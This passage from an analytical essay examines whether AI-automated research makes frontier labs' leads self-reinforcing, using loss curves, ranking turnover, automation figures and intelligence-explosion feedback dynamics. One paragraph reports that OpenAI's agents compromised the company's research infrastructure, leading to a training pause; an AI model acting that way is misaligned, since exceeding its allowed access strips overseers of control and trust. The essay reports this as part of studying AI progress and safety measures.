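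A rough average supports gw. If the model with a loss of 0.76 was GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.15 in the three and two-thirds years after GPT-4, or about 0.04 a year. A lab that could have improved steadily at that rate, but stalled for most of the period and then caught up, would show a sharp break even if its researchers' pace never changed.

The timing of the break also fits this explanation. A model released in February 2026 began training in 2025, and OpenAI's agents did not match its staff in working time until June. Automation could have helped with the later models, including GPT-6.2, but it is unlikely to have caused the break. The measurement is also uncertain. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. The sample of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact.

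Even if automation explained all of the fall in loss, the data would be of little use for studying leads, because OpenAI's loss curve can't be compared with Anthropic's.

### Four signs of a self-reinforcing lead

If automation had made leads self-reinforcing, labs should hold first place for longer, followers should fall further behind, the number of contenders should shrink, and the labs with the most automated research should pull away from the others. Late 2026 gives the following readings:

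| Sign | Evidence in late 2026 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lab leads | The last two completed leads were about 12 weeks and under 10 weeks. Anthropic's present lead is less than four weeks old and has become a tie. | Not seen, but the current lead is too recent to judge |
| Growing lags | Chinese and open-weight models were as little as two months behind on one index, and several months on others. | Mixed |
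| Fewer contenders | Anthropic and OpenAI lead most broad tests, but Google has recovered and several others are in pursuit. | Mixed |
| Most automated labs pull away | Anthropic improved faster than OpenAI but only drew level. Google and others have published no comparable figures. | Cannot be read |

Lead times are the clearest of the four, and they suggest lasting turnover. OpenAI's long runs in first place in 2025 and 2026 lasted 216 and 180 days, mostly before agents did much of its research. No lead since June has lasted nearly as long. But shorter leads may also result from faster releases. Epoch AI ranks models by release date, so if automation helps every lab release more often, first place will change hands more often, even between labs when the real gap between them is growing.

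Lags could also mislead in the opposite direction. In the gap equation, when leader and follower both speed up, the follower's lag in months shrinks at first while the gap in capability grows. Both hypotheses therefore predict a short lag in the first months of automation. The gap in ECI points would be more informative, but in the latest broad comparison for open-weight models it grew from 7 points to 8, which is within the noise, and that comparison mostly covers work from before the summer.

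The number of contenders depends on the definition. There are two or three if a contender must come first on a broad index. More labs are within a few months of first place than in the spring, when Google had no competitive model and Amazon had not yet released Ergo. A lab can also stay in contention for some time after its research has fallen behind, by releasing models it trained earlier.

The last sign would separate the hypotheses best, because it ties a lab's progress to its automation. If Google's research was as automated as Anthropic's during Google's recovery, the recovery shows only that one automated lab can catch another. If Google's research was much less automated, the recovery is strong evidence that automation had not yet given the leaders an edge Google couldn't overcome. Nobody outside Google can tell which is true without its figures.

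### Why the evidence is thin

First place on the ECI has changed labs only twice since the start of September. If the two changes were independent evidence, at odds of 8 to 7 each, together they would favour lasting turnover by only about 1.3 to 1. But they aren't fully independent, because labs of similar strength with staggered releases will pass each other repeatedly for the same reason. A difference of two or three ECI points can also be noise.

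The delay between automation and its results is a bigger problem. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time. In each round, a better model has to help find better methods, and then the lab has to train a new model with them. The paper finds that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The more important consequence of the delay for late 2026 is that few rounds have taken place.

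For a model released in mid-November after three or four months of training, the lab had to settle most of the design by July or August, using research from the spring and early summer. At Anthropic, Claude's share of the lead work rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent between February and August, so most of that research came from months when its share was still low. The effects of August's level of automation should appear mainly in models from early 2027. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a model's arrival and its effect on later ones.

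This delay weakens the case both for and against reinforcement after automation. If the models of autumn 2026 came largely from earlier, less automated research, Claude leading a quarter of the work can't explain much of their rapid improvement. Anyone who credits automation for the acceleration has to point to faster effects, such as help with debugging, evaluation and the last stages of training.

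There are no comparable figures for automation at different labs. Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI reports success rates and running time, so it is unclear which is more automated. Epoch AI has outlined a scheme that labs could share, dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. OpenAI used the six categories in September to sort what its agents were doing. But the ratings are Epoch AI's judgments about AI in general, and no lab has published its own ratings for every task.

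Safety measures also make the record harder to interpret. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for about two weeks from 20 July 2026, after its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. In August it further restricted work with the Astra model. Computation for Astra-class models fell by another 59 percent in a week, though increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. When leads last only weeks, a two-week pause can determine who is ahead in September for reasons unrelated to whether leads reinforce themselves.

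Shared limits on training would disturb the pattern further. Pachocki proposed that labs stop at agreed levels of pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, and Kaplan has expressed interest in shared measures of this kind. The first lab to reach such a limit would have to wait while others approached it, so leads would be short even if they would otherwise have reinforced themselves. Labs might then compete on whatever the limit did not cover. According to Lorica, Anthropic has warned that a cap on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

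Better evidence may come soon. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend covers only a few months of steep growth, and the hardest parts of research may take longest to automate. If the trend holds, the resulting models should start to appear in the second half of 2027.
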